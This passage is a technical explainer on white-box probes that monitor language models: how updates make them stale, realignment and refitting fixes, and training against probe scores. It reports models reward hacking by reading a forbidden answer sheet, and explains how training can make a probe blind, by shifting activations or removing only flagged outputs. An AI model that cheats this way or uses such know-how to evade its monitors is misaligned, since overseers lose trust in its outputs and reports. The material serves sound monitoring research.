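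Realignment fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe can be reused. Duan fitted such maps without labels and reports that they repaired all 111 stale results in a smaller test. The criterion was lenient, since a result counted as repaired if the map recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70. But the private-information monitor returned almost exactly to its original AUROC of 0.855.

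An affine map between activations with 4,096 entries has about 16.8 million numbers to fit. Each text supplies 4,096 equations, so determining the map without further assumptions takes at least 4,097 texts. With fewer, the engineer has to penalise large entries or allow only certain maps, such as rotations. When Shire and Kim tried both on stored prompts, the AUROC stayed high, but the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a penalised map and in 13 of 27 with a rotation. The engineer should therefore reset the threshold after realigning, using harmless prompts that she did not use to fit the map.

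A simpler form of realignment recomputes the mean and standard deviation of each entry on the new model. This can introduce errors if the new sample has a different mix of classes from the original. Suppose half the original sample was harmful, and scores averaged −5 for harmless inputs and 5 for harmful ones, for an overall average of 0. Recentring on harmless traffic alone moves the harmless average from −5 to 0, much closer to the threshold. Shire and Kim saw false positive rates of 5 to 24 times the target when they used traffic that was 99% harmless.

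Other methods define the probe in terms of the activations, so that it changes when they do. Leask and Al Moubayed, in *Probing by Analogy*, write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations. If an update rotates all the activations, applying the same weights to the new ones gives the rotated direction. They describe their probes as invariant to any affine map, and conclude that simple transformations partly explain why some probes transfer poorly from base models to fine-tuned ones.

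Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each activation with its angles to the activations of 300 or 600 fixed texts, called anchors. The list of angles has the same length for every model, so a probe fitted to one model can run on another whose activations have a different dimension. Rotating all of a model's activations together preserves the angles, but adding the same vector to all of them can change the angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart, but adding (10, 10) to both leaves them about 5° apart.

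Reusing a probe this way requires the new model's activations for the anchors, but no labels from that model. Bakker and Louizos chose among probes from several labelled models and found that the chosen probe kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC, depending on the type of task. For predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem, the AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.818 for a probe fitted to the model itself. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, the transferred probe's AUROC was 0.524, although a probe fitted to that model reached about 0.785, so the activations did contain the information. Bakker and Louizos leave methods for predicting such failures to future work.

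Refitting is the most reliable fix if the old labels still apply. In 42 cases that Duan checked, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The engineer's labels depend only on the text, so she can run her 400 examples through the new model and refit the probe. If they recorded whether the model's answers were correct, she would have to collect and label the new model's answers.

She can also reuse her held-out texts if neither the update nor her choices depended on them. Reusing them raises the Hoeffding term, as choosing among several probes does. Covering 12 successive versions of the model with the same 1,000 texts raises it from 0.039 to 0.052.

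### Training on a probe's score

A developer may also use a probe to change the model. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so subtracting a probe's score from the reward discourages whatever the probe detects. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probes this way to reduce hallucinations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, studies this and related methods on language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

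Fel and colleagues report that penalising a probe's score during training suppressed reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) without reducing honest performance. The effect carried over from maths puzzles to chess problems. According to Booth, models trained on the puzzles without the penalty looked at a forbidden answer sheet in 99% of chess problems, compared with under 1% for models trained with it. Booth estimates that the tested models are roughly 1/300 of the size of the most capable systems, so the results may not hold for those systems.

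Training the model using the probe makes the feature map depend on the labelled sample to which the probe was fitted, as fine-tuning on the probe's labels does. The margin bounds then no longer hold, even for a refitted probe, and the engineer needs a held-out set that influenced neither the probe nor the model's training.

Training changes the model's outputs as well as its activations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs involve cheating and the probe flags 90 of those 100. If training removed exactly the outputs that the probe flags, the probe would miss all ten remaining cases. Its detection rate would fall from 90% to 0, even if its weights and the feature map had not changed. Real training is less selective, but it can still lower the detection rate in this way, so the engineer has to measure detection on outputs from the trained model.

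A probe's reliability also depends on how the developer uses its score during training. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe became much less reliable when training could lower its score by directly changing the activations, though a refitted linear probe recovered the signal. When the score affected only which outputs training rewarded, the original probe remained largely reliable. In an experiment on harmful answers, they computed the rewards with a frozen copy of the initial model. This reduced harmful answers more than continuously updated probes did at the same level of usefulness, and left the trained model easier to monitor.

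A refitted linear probe can miss information that remains in the activations. In one experiment on an image classifier, Fel and colleagues made the average activations for two kinds of background equal at one layer. At that layer, the original probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. Two classes can have the same average and still differ in spread. If an activation entry is 1 or −1 for one class and 3 or −3 for the other, no single threshold on the entry separates them, but a threshold on its square does.

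Successful training also increases the amount of labelling the evaluation requires. If one output in 1,000 still involves cheating, the engineer would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 cases for measuring the detection rate.
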